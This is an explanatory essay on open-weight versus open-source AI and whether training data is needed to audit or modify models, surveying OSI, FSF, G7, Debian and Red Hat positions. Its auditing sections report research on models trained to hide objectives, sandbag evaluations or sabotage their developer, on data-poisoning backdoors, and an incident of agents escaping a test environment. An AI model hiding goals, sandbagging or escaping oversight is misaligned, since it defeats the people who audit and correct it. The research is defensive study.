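In March 2024 Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer, noticed that remote logins to some Debian machines were using too much processor time, and that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz, a compression tool used by most Linux systems, and found a backdoor that seemed to let an attacker in through the login program. Freund reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that one part of the backdoor was only in the release tarballs for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. People who built xz from the project's repository got a program without the backdoor, which is a good argument for building from the inputs instead of relying on the files a maintainer uploads.

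A developer called kpcyrd drew that lesson on a mailing list about reproducible builds, arguing that distributions should stop accepting pre-processed build files as source because they are clearly not the preferred form for modification. Adrian Bunk of Debian disagreed. The attacker had hidden the malicious lines in `build-to-host.m4`, a handwritten file that a tool called autoconf uses to help generate the build script. In *New supply-chain security tool* (Bunk, 2024), he called the file "a source file in the preferred form" and added that Debian had regenerated the autoconf output when it built its packages. Debian had therefore regenerated the backdoor from the altered source. Bunk attached the file and asked whether kpcyrd could find the malicious part without help.

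The rest of the backdoor was in the repository all along. The attacker, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan, had added it inside two compressed test files. Cox (2024) explains in *The xz attack shell script* why they drew no suspicion. According to a notice already in that directory, people had made many of the test files by hand, so there was no better "source code" for them than the files themselves. The attacker later had to replace the two files because of a bug, and wrote in the accompanying message that the new ones used a constant seed so that others could reproduce them, but nobody seems to have tried.

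Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, proposes building xz once from the tarball and once from the repository, then comparing the results. Without tampering, the two builds match bit for bit, so any difference would be a warning. The check is sensible, but the malicious script acted only if it detected a Debian or RPM package build, so a comparison on another system, such as NixOS, might have found no difference. If the attacker had put the whole backdoor in the repository, the two builds would have matched on every system.

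Outsiders therefore need to know that a release came from the published inputs and that those inputs are harmless. Both are harder to establish for a language model.

### What the weights allow

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), white-box access (to the weights and internal activity) and "outside-the-box" access (to training data, source code and logs). Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the first two.

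*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to also inspecting every component. It also points out that an auditor needs the trained model to know which model the developer will release, because one training procedure can produce many different models, as happened in the Pythia reruns. Someone with the recipe but not the weights could study how a developer makes models but could not test the one people use.

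With the weights, outsiders can also test a model without the developer's permission. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. Tan and colleagues note that even in ordinary testing through a company's interface, researchers often can't confirm which version of a model they are using. A downloaded model stays the same, and its user can test it on anything.

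How much internal activity adds to such tests depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to recognise lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They gave the probes the text of each reply, then the word probabilities, then the activity in the model's layers one by one, starting nearest the output. The layer nearest the output helped a great deal, and the others added little. When the task was to estimate whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently, more queries helped more than access to the classifier's internals.

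People with the weights can also train a model further to see what it is capable of. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether this exposes models that hide their abilities during evaluations. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours on them, using prompts and probes, and classified one of the five correctly. With training allowed and 80 more hours, it got two right, which is still worse than guessing. Training on a single worked example brought out the full ability of both deceptive models, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too, so improvement did not prove deception. The method is better for measuring a model's abilities than for finding out whether it was hiding them.

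Auditors do better against models that don't conceal their behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and raised no false alarm about two harmless ones. The test was in-house, and Anthropic had not trained the three models to hide their sabotage.

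### Searching for a hidden objective

The most direct evidence on the value of the recipe comes from an experiment that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed.

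This supports giving outsiders more than an interface, but it is weak evidence about open-weight models. Some people had both the weights and the data, and the others had neither. No team had only the weights, as most people who download a model do. Four teams are also too few to rule out luck or differences in skill.

AI agents can repeat such an exercise many times without learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent with a chat window, tools for reading the model's internal activity and a search engine for the model's training data. The agent found the same objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The tools for reading internal activity and the search engine were both key to success. This is better evidence that data helps, but Anthropic had also used the exercise to develop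 the agent and warns that the results may therefore be unrepresentative.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, which had a second model write many openings for the tested model to continue. Tools that read internal activity helped on some models, but did three to four percentage points worse than ordinary chat on those trained most strongly against confessing.

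None of these tools searched the training data, so the test doesn't measure what a recipe would add, though one case suggests it. A model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and the investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training examples had. With this clue, the investigator discovered the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Weights can therefore reveal something about the training data, but anyone with the training examples could have found the same clue by reading them.

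### Tracing an answer to the training text

A fully open model lets people look up where its wording may have come from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from one of the Allen Institute's Olmo 2 models with the model's full training data. For the largest version, that data is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

Scanning that much text for every answer would take far too long, so the tool relies on a list prepared in advance. Take the text "the cat and the dog". Starting from each word in turn and sorting the results alphabetically gives:

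- and the dog
- cat and the dog
- dog
- the cat and the dog
- the dog

Both places where "the" occurs are now next to each other. To find any phrase, a program can check the middle of the list, discard the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeat, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. The tool finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps those with the least common wording, and shows up to ten documents for each. It takes about four and a half seconds to process an average answer of 458 tokens.

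For example, when Olmo generated the claim that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found documents containing those words, and a user could open the original web page and judge whether to believe it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. The model may have learned the same fact from hundreds of pages with different wording.

The tool also misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on seven-token snippets, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. Each new name breaks the match into short fragments that occur in many files.

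### Test questions and copied works

Model developers advertise scores on standard tests, and Stoltz and colleagues list test questions leaking into the training data among the main problems with these scores. A model trained on the questions may be reproducing memorized answers. Someone with only the weights can write new questions of similar difficulty and compare the scores. A large drop suggests leakage, but the new questions may just be harder. Someone with the training data can search it for the original test questions.

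The search results still need interpretation. Olmo solved a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and Liu and colleagues found one step of its solution, 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210, verbatim in the post-training data. This calculation gives the number of ways to choose four things from ten. Any exercise about choosing four from ten might contain it, so the match doesn't show that the model was trained on the competition problem. Searching for the problem's own wording would be more informative, though it would miss a translation or paraphrase.

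A novelist who suspects that a developer trained on her book faces similar limits. With the weights, she can give the model her first paragraph and see whether it continues with the second. If it reproduces several pages, the text was almost certainly in its training data, perhaps from a website that quoted it. If it doesn't, she learns very little, because models don't memorise most of their training text. With the training data, she can search for her sentences directly and easily find any exact copy.

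### Planted documents

Harmful data is much harder to find when nobody knows what it looks like. In data poisoning, attackers can publish web pages in the hope that developers will collect them and the model will learn a behaviour from them. If the behaviour appears only after a trigger phrase, ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many planted documents it takes to poison a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up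 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and on how far training has progressed, which complicates this result. But even if a larger model needed several times as many documents, those documents would still be a tiny fraction of its data.

If 250 of Olmo 2's 3.2 billion documents were planted, someone who read a million documents chosen at random would have about an 8% chance of seeing a planted one. Reading all 4.6 trillion tokens at 250 words a minute would take a person roughly 26,000 years without a break. Software can scan the text quickly, but someone has to specify what to look for, and Souly and colleagues cite an attack in which the trigger never appears in the training data.

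Publishing the data still helps defenders, because the attacker has to choose the documents first and everyone else can examine them for years afterwards. If a user notices a strange response, somebody can search the data for the documents that caused it and remove them before the next training run. Freund found the xz backdoor similarly, by noticing a symptom and tracing it through files that anyone could open. With only the weights, people could confirm the symptom and perhaps train it away, but they could not find the documents that caused it.

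Open recipes also let outsiders study the threat. Souly and colleagues ran some of their experiments by restarting EleutherAI's Pythia from a published snapshot halfway through its training. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used the Allen Institute's published filters to estimate how much text planted in web comments would reach a training set. They simulated the planting on stored copies of pages, so as not to harm real websites. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections, text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters:

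0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The estimate is 0.13% of pages, which is twice Wikipedia's share of the institute's own collection. Nobody could make this estimate for a developer that keeps its filters secret.

It is less clear how much of the effect lasts until release. Graf and colleagues planted comments favouring one company over a rival and then gave the models ordinary instruction training. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the bias, but one with 709 million kept under 15%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) credits Souly and colleagues with showing that planted behaviour survives post-training, but Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether backdoors would persist through realistic post-training.

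### Whether the published data produced the weights

All of these searches assume that the developer published the data it actually used. A dishonest developer could train on a secret dataset and publish a clean one. It could also follow its published recipe and then fine-tune the model on a few hundred undisclosed examples. The second case would resemble the xz tarball, which differed from the repository by one added file.

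Outsiders can sometimes disprove a developer's account of its training data. If a model reproduces three pages of a novel and no part of them appears in the published data, that data is incomplete. But even if the published data contains everything the model reproduces, the account could still be false, because a few omitted documents might leave no trace in the model's ordinary answers.

Malka's comparison of two builds would show whether released weights had been tampered with if training took as little compute as compiling xz and were as repeatable. But ordinary training reruns produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Comparing the models' behaviour instead could miss a backdoor that activates only on a particular trigger.

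Bit-exact training, as in Gensyn's Open-1B, allows a cheaper check, provided that the developer publishes the data and enough snapshots for outsiders to replay single steps. Suppose a developer secretly added documents to *k* steps, and outsiders replay a random fraction *f* of all the steps. The chance that they catch at least one altered step is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

Replaying 1% of the run would expose the tampering 92% of the time if the developer had altered 250 steps, but only 5% of the time if it had altered five. Concentrating the planted documents in so few steps may weaken the attack. Souly and colleagues found that models had to be trained on more planted documents when each batch contained many of them, possibly because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate steps.

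The replays would have to cover every stage up to the released file, including post-training, since any unchecked stage could hide a secret fine-tune. They would confirm only that the developer used the data it published. If the developer had unknowingly collected 250 planted web pages, every step would still match, just as Debian's build correctly turned the altered xz source into a working backdoor.

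## Where have free-software and open-source bodies drawn the line?

Training data allows changes and checks that the weights alone do not, but developers often can't or won't share it. The organisations that define free and open source software have had to decide whether a release without the data still qualifies. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the Open Source Definition and approves licences that meet it, accepts a detailed description in place of some data. The Free Software Foundation asks for all the training data. Debian's developers nearly voted on the question in 2025. Red Hat, a company that sells open source software, thinks weights are enough.

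### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Definition has its own version of the GPL's test. It requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify and excludes "the output of a preprocessor or translator", which rules out a generated parser such as `add.tab.c`. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear answer when the organisation set out to find the equivalent form for an AI system.

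In 2024 it published its answer as version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition. There the Open Source Initiative lists three things that the preferred form must include:

- data information, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system
- the complete code for processing the data, training the model and running it
- the parameters, such as the weights.

The same list applies to anyone who offers only "Open Source weights", so a developer can't avoid it by calling the release something smaller than a system.

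What the developer has to do about the data depends on its legal status. The OSI's answers distinguish four kinds:

| Kind of training data | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | The data |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Full details of where to find it |
| Obtainable: a third party supplies it, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it |
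| Unshareable: for example, personal medical records | A detailed description |

For data that can't be shared, the OSI imagines a hospital using a description of the data to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. The hospital would get a new model of the same type, which would count as a mimic under Debian's rationale.

The OSI argues that training data is not source code. It says people write the Linux kernel's source code, can read it and can reliably rebuild the binary from it, whereas a model acquires its behaviour in training, which even its developers struggle to repeat. These differences are real, but the GPL's test depends on which form people prefer to modify, not on who wrote it or how reliably a machine can convert it. The OSI has more relevant evidence from volunteers who analysed existing systems and judged the training and data-processing code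 more important than the data for modifying a model.

The OSI also wants open source AI to exist in fields such as medicine, where the law often prevents developers from sharing data. It expects that open source AI would be confined to a tiny niche if every release had to include everything. That may be a good reason for a lenient rule, but it is unrelated to how people modify models.

### Critics on both sides

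In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) called the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI terrible because it allowed secret training data. He considers the data a neural network's source code, since "it's how the model gets programmed", and suggested calling releases without it "open weights". Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, proposed a similar rule, quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?*. He would require the system's software to meet the original definition, and the training data too, because he considers the data the model's source code.

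Contributors to the OSI's forum made the same case with examples from ordinary software. In a thread on draft 0.0.9 of the definition, one argued that if every compiled copy of PostgreSQL disappeared, anyone with the source could recreate the program at once, whereas rebuilding lost weights would require both the code and the data. Another, in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, said that nobody would call a project open source if two of its libraries were proprietary, however well documented they were.

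The PostgreSQL comparison is weaker than it seems, because retraining usually produces only a similar model. The comparison with libraries is harder to answer. All Things Open, which organises open source conferences, published a defence of data information as the approach Stallman used in the GPL. But the GPL requires the preferred form itself, so Bob could not comply by sending his users a careful description of `add.y`.

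In *Training data access*, a contributor who opposed requiring the training data argued that a model does not resemble a binary, because its operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the data. But a compiled program's operations are also exactly defined, and anyone can list its instructions without the source code.

Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, replied in the comments on Schneier's post that Meta and similar companies vehemently opposed the definition. He also said the definition did not permit secret data, because it required developers to release all the data they could legally share. He asked whether critics wanted open source AI trained on medical records, or by federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model without pooling their data.

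Maffulli's account is stricter than the text of the definition, which requires a description of all the data and lists of where to get the parts that others can obtain. The definition does not explicitly require anyone to share the data itself. Suppose a company owns a collection of manuals that it could lawfully publish but prefers not to. Under the OSI's answers, it would probably have to share the manuals, but it could argue from the definition that a description is enough.

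Others found the definition too strict. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a European group that promotes open source offices within organisations, record the objection that people have made thousands of Llama derivatives without Meta's training or data-processing code. If people don't need that code to modify a model, the definition requires too much. But most of the derivatives are fine-tunes and adapters, so they show only that people don't need the code for those kinds of change.

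The OSI's volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. All five models that passed had public training data, so the disputed exception did not affect which models passed.

### The G7's narrower exception

The OSI's definition was still at version 1.0 in the summer of 2026, but by then its staff had helped governments write a stricter one. The G7's digital ministers approved it on 29 May in a non-binding document that divides releases into four tiers (G7, 2026). "Weights Available AI" comes with weights and the code to run them, under a licence that restricts use. "Open Weights AI" has the same contents under an open source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data. If sharing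 the data is "legally or technically impossible", the developer must provide data information instead. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the training data in every case.

The Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledges that this narrows the exception in its own definition. The company with the manuals could no longer withhold them. But the G7's text does not explain what makes sharing technically impossible, so a developer with hundreds of terabytes of text might claim that sharing it is impossible.

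O'Grady (2026), in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, wrote that few developers had adopted the OSI's definition in nearly two years. None of the 40 models with downloadable weights he surveyed reached either open source tier, though he left out Olmo and Pythia, which he thought could not compete with the models he was tracking. He expects "open weights" to become the usual term and doesn't mind if hardly anyone qualifies for the stricter one, as long as it keeps its meaning.

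### The Free Software Foundation's list

The Free Software Foundation announced its own work on the question in 2024. In a passage that FOSS Force quotes, the foundation declined to call a machine-learning application free unless all its training data and the scripts for processing that data respect the four freedoms. These are the freedoms to run a program, to study and change it, to share copies, and to share modified versions.

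The foundation accepted that some developers have valid moral reasons to withhold data, and gave the OSI's example of medical records. It would call such an application nonfree, but thought using it could be "ethically excusable" if it did something vital, such as diagnosing disease. Even then, the software would have to be free, and users would need a form that supported incremental training, retraining from scratch, or both.

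In *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a thread on the OSI's forum, one contributor welcomed the FSF's announcement as a break with the OSI. Another replied that the two organisations agree on the main point, that training data is not source code in the usual sense, and that the FSF had not unequivocally demanded the data. The two do agree in part, but the FSF did demand the data as a condition of calling an application free. Its exceptions concern only whether using a nonfree application can be ethical.

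Two Free Software Foundation staff members, Kooyman and Siewicz, explained their thinking in February 2025 at FOSDEM, a free software conference in Brussels. Their slides, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, state that the non-software parts of a machine-learning system have no equivalent of source code. The foundation, which wrote the GPL's preferred-form test, was therefore not applying that test directly to weights. It asked what people need to study and modify a system, and named training and testing data, the model's structure, its starting values and settings such as the learning rate.

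In the recorded talk, the Free Software Foundation (2025) argues that incremental training is not enough because it can't remove a bias that a model has already learned. The speakers said they were not machine-learning experts. Their claim is too strong in general, since fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, but the unlearning experiments do support their suspicion that some of what the model learned may remain after its behavior changes.

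They also asked people not to think only of large language models, since many smaller systems learn from datasets that a developer could manage and publish. The foundation wanted a standard that would last another 40 years. If some systems could never meet it, they would be nonfree, and Krzysztof Siewicz, the foundation's licensing manager, said it was not looking for ways to make exceptions.

The foundation's later statements are more specific. In March 2026 it announced that Anthropic's training data apparently included *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of Stallman in which the foundation holds a copyright. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes its request that developers give every user the complete training inputs, the model, the training settings and the software's source code. The foundation had not sued, but it said that if it joined such a lawsuit and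 won, it would ask for users' freedom as compensation.

The Free Software Foundation gave nearly the same list in April, while criticising "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid uses such as surveillance. According to the statement in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, these licences don't provide what users need to control their own computing. Both lists name training inputs and source code separately, which fits the view in the FOSDEM slides. The foundation wants the data because users need it, so it doesn't have to prove that data is source code.

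### The Conservancy's ideal system

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects and enforces the GPL, formed a committee in 2022 after Microsoft's GitHub announced Copilot, a programming assistant. The committee's statement, in *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024), describes an ideal programming assistant. Its developers would publish the weights, settings and all the software under free licences. They would also identify all the training data, which would be free for anyone to download under a free licence. When the assistant repeated part of its training data, it would tell the user and help add the right licence notice.

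The ideal assistant would also help people write only free software. A licence that enforced this would conflict with the freedom to use a program for any purpose, which both the OSI and the Free Software Foundation insist on. The committee avoids the conflict by calling its statement aspirational, not a definition. It worried that a premature definition would set a minimum low enough for companies to meet with products they already sold.

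The Conservancy's Bradley Kuhn was less certain than its statement might suggest. According to the OSPO Alliance's slides, he said he did not yet know whether respecting users' rights required publicly available training sets, and that a reasonable answer would take at least a decade.

### Debian's postponed vote

Debian's developers have to apply the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), which require source code, to particular files. The main section of their archive holds software that meets the guidelines. Free programs that depend on something outside main go into contrib, and works under restrictive licences go into non-free.

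Calling weights data instead of software would not exempt them from Debian's guidelines. As smcv (2025) explained in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*, Debian applies its guidelines to everything it distributes, while many other distributions apply such rules only to executable code. Fedora, for example, puts the game Alien Arena in its equivalent of Debian's main, while Debian puts the free game engine in contrib and the restrictively licensed artwork in non-free.

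In April 2025 Mo Zhou, who had raised concerns about neural networks in 2018 under the name Lumin, asked Debian to vote on trained models. The proposal, recorded in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025), would have excluded from main any model released under a free licence without its original training data or program. Eight developers seconded the proposal, which did not specify whether such models could go into non-free.

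In a rationale on Debian's website, Zhou compares training a model with compiling the editor Emacs. The compiler gcc turns the source file `emacs.c` into an executable, and training software turns data into a model, so Zhou concludes that the data must be the model's source. The comparison leaves out fine-tuning, in which the old model is also an input. But Zhou also makes a practical argument about distributors. Without the recipe, they receive a security fix as a difference between two files of numbers, which only the original developer can understand. Retraining would change most of the numbers too, but other people could read what had changed in the data.

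Thorsten Glaser responded with *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*. It would allow a package in main to contain a pretrained model, provided that others could regenerate the model using only Debian's tools. Debian already accepts some other precompiled files on this condition. The regenerated model would have to be "effectively identical", though not bit-for-bit the same.

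Few language models could meet Glaser's requirements. Ordinary reruns of the training produce results that differ too much. Exact reruns of Open-1B rely on Gensyn's proprietary library, but Glaser wanted all the training software to be in Debian's main archive. He also required every work in the training data to be available under a free licence.

Glaser also went further than Zhou by treating a model's output as derived from its training data. On that view, Debian could not put a program in main if it was written with help from a nonfree model. geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, called this hugely impractical because so many contributors already used such tools. geofft also pointed out that Zhou's proposal did not make clear where the data had to be. Ian Jackson, a Debian developer, read it as requiring the data and training code to be in main, whereas Stefano Zacchiroli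 had asked whether Debian might point to copies on other people's servers.

### A backgammon program

Debian had shipped trained weights for years without discussing any of this. Its package of gnubg, a backgammon program, dates from 2001 and includes a neural network that helps the computer play. In *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, Russ Allbery wrote that he had maintained the package for years, never included the training data and treated the weights "like they were the source code". Nobody complained, but when he thought about it properly, he was no longer sure he had been right, because anyone who wanted to retrain the network would normally start from the existing data.

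In another message Allbery wrote that the most consistent rule would be to treat weights as the binary output of a compiler and put the training data in the archive. He was sympathetic to this rule but doubted Debian could follow it. The data is often huge, and checking that it produces the model could take more computing than the project wants to pay for. Some developers will have thrown the data away. Even the gnubg data, which Zacchiroli believed was available, came without a declared licence.

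Allbery also said he had often patched gnubg's ordinary source code but had never considered changing the training data and retraining. This is good evidence that packagers rarely need the data, but it doesn't show that the weights were the preferred form, because he didn't describe modifying those either.

Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025, calling the community "underprepared to vote on this", and planned to search the archive for packages that the rule would affect (Zhou, 2025, *withdrawing Proposal A*). Sam Hartman had drafted another option, which did not have enough seconders. He withdrew it the same day to make an accidental vote less likely (Hartman, 2025, *Withdrawing my option*).

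Zhou also planned to use a Raspberry Pi to hide a backdoor in a small neural network and see how people would fix the network by modifying its matrices. Most would probably fine-tune it instead of editing numbers by hand, and would then struggle to show that the backdoor was gone.

Debian still has no specific rule on whether a model in main needs its training data. The project's page on the 2025 resolution lists a withdrawn proposal and no result, and the 2026 vote was on AI-written contributions instead. Current practice is inconsistent, since Debian ships gnubg with its weights but Leela Zero without them.

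Andrea Pappacoda, who had seconded Zhou's proposal, described Debian as still rethinking its guidelines that November. In the slides for *Why you cannot “apt install” an LLM (yet)*, Pappacoda (2025) put the original dataset for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at 40 gigabytes, when Debian's largest package was one gigabyte. But Pappacoda also noted that a hobby project had trained the smallest GPT-2 in 20 minutes, and that TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories, is about two gigabytes. A small language model with its complete recipe might therefore fit into Debian before anyone settles the policy for large ones.

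### Weights alone

Red Hat sets a lower minimum for open source AI, which is weights under an open source licence together with open source software. Chris Wright, its chief technology officer, said in early 2025 that he did not consider training data the preferred form because the data is vast and any single item has only a "tenuous and indirect connection" to the finished model's behaviour. He added that people make most improvements to models by adjusting the weights, without using the original data.

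The counts of derivatives on Hugging Face support Wright on fine-tuning. His point about single items is less convincing as an argument for leaving out the data, because 250 planted documents were enough to give the models in Souly and colleagues' experiments a hidden behaviour. Red Hat also has an interest in the answer, because it promotes the Granite models of its parent company, IBM. O'Grady found that IBM documents their training in detail but doesn't publish the training code, so Granite can be open source by Red Hat's standard but not by the OSI's.

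*What should open source AI mean?* (Brooks, Craven and colleagues, 2025) presents separate views from people within Red Hat, who disagree about how much weights provide. Jason Brooks points out that anyone with a laptop can change the Linux kernel, compile it and run it, whereas only a very large organisation could do the same from a typical language model's training data. He would concentrate on released weights because small groups can modify them. Erik Erlandson replies that weights offer neither the transparency nor the reproducibility that people expect of open source. He does not think full openness would hurt business, since Red Hat made its money packaging software that customers could have built themselves.

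Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame, writing in the same collection, argues that the answer should depend on who is using the model. A campaign group that wants its own assistant can fine-tune a model without the original data, but researchers studying exactly how the model works need the data too. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded, likewise opposes a single definition and warns that a strict one could discourage developers from releasing models at all.

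A group called the Open Source Alliance proposed a separate name for weights-only releases. OpenUK's *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* (2025) reports the launch of its draft that January. OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* calls training data the true "source" and tells publishers to use the term "open weight" when the data is missing or lacks a suitable licence. The drafters therefore agree with Schneier about what source code is, but accept that many developers will release only weights.

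The draft follows the Open Source Definition closely, with one important change. It requires the form in which a practitioner would *use* the weights, rather than the form in which a programmer would prefer to *modify* a program. It also lets publishers offer quantised copies if they clearly distinguish them from the original weights. The drafters wrote its ten rules for releases that they think should not be called open source AI, although FOSS Force presents the rules as criteria for open source AI.

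### Facts and aims

The positions compare as follows. All of them require the weights.

| Position | Training code | Training data | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSI, version 1.0 | Required | Description and sources; also the shareable data, according to the OSI's answers | Published definition |
| G7, "Open Source AI" | Required | Required unless sharing is impossible | Non-binding |
| Free Software Foundation | Required, with settings | All of it | Public statements |
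| Software Freedom Conservancy | Required | All of it, public and under a free licence | Aspiration |
| Zhou's proposal to Debian | Required | Original data | Withdrawn |
| Glaser's proposal to Debian | Required, in main | All of it, under free licences | No vote |
| Red Hat | Not required | Not required | Company's view |
| Open Weight Definition | Not required | Not required | Draft |

Experiments could settle some of the disagreements. The Free Software Foundation says further training can't remove a bias, a claim someone could test for a given bias and method. The OSI's volunteers rated training code above data. That ranking is plausible for a developer who wants to run the same process on new text, but wrong for one who wants to delete something from the old text.

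Red Hat and Zhou disagree little about the facts. Wright says that most people modify models without the original data. Zhou accepts that people can fine-tune this way, but objects that a rule based on fine-tuning excludes the minority who want to make deeper changes. They differ on whether a release should serve the most common changes or all of them, which the GPL's definition leaves open.

Medical records show most clearly how the aims of the OSI and the Free Software Foundation differ. Both agree that a hospital may have good reasons to keep its patients' records private, and that people may be right to use a model trained on them. The OSI would still call the model open source if it met the other requirements, because it wants open source AI to compete in medicine. The foundation would call it nonfree, because it wants "free" to mean that users have everything they need to control the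 system. Both answers follow from these aims, so no discovery about fine-tuning would change them.

Brooks's case for concentrating on weights depends partly on the cost of retraining, so it would weaken if a laptop could retrain a model. Allbery's doubts about a strict rule for Debian would also shrink, though he would still have to find the data and establish its licence. Cheaper training would affect the Free Software Foundation's position less, because it already asks for the data despite the current cost of training.

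## What do developers release, and why do most keep the data back?

Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights, a licence and some account of how they trained the model. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) puts Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in this group. A smaller group also publishes the data and training code. It includes EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Hugging Face and Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford. NVIDIA publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

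### What comes with each model

The table covers one leading open-weight model and four releases that are largely or fully open. The Chinese company Moonshot AI developed Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus. "Not listed" means the developer doesn't mention the item when describing what it publishes.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nemotron 3.5 | Apertus | Marin | Olmo 3.1 |
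|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base weights | Earlier K3 model | Published for Nemotron 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pretraining data | No | Much of it | Yes, mainly as scripts that rebuild it | Yes | Yes |
| Post-training data | No | Much of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | Recipes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
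| Logs | No | Not listed | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Moonshot's own | OpenMDW-1.1 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training and promises the full weights by 4 November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they appeared on Hugging Face. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion 8-bit weights, which take up roughly 2.8 terabytes. If Moonshot also has a higher-precision copy, the public one is a slightly worse starting point for further training.

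Moonshot's choices are typical. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the Open Source AI Definition requires. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek released R1's weights and a description of its training methods, but no training data.

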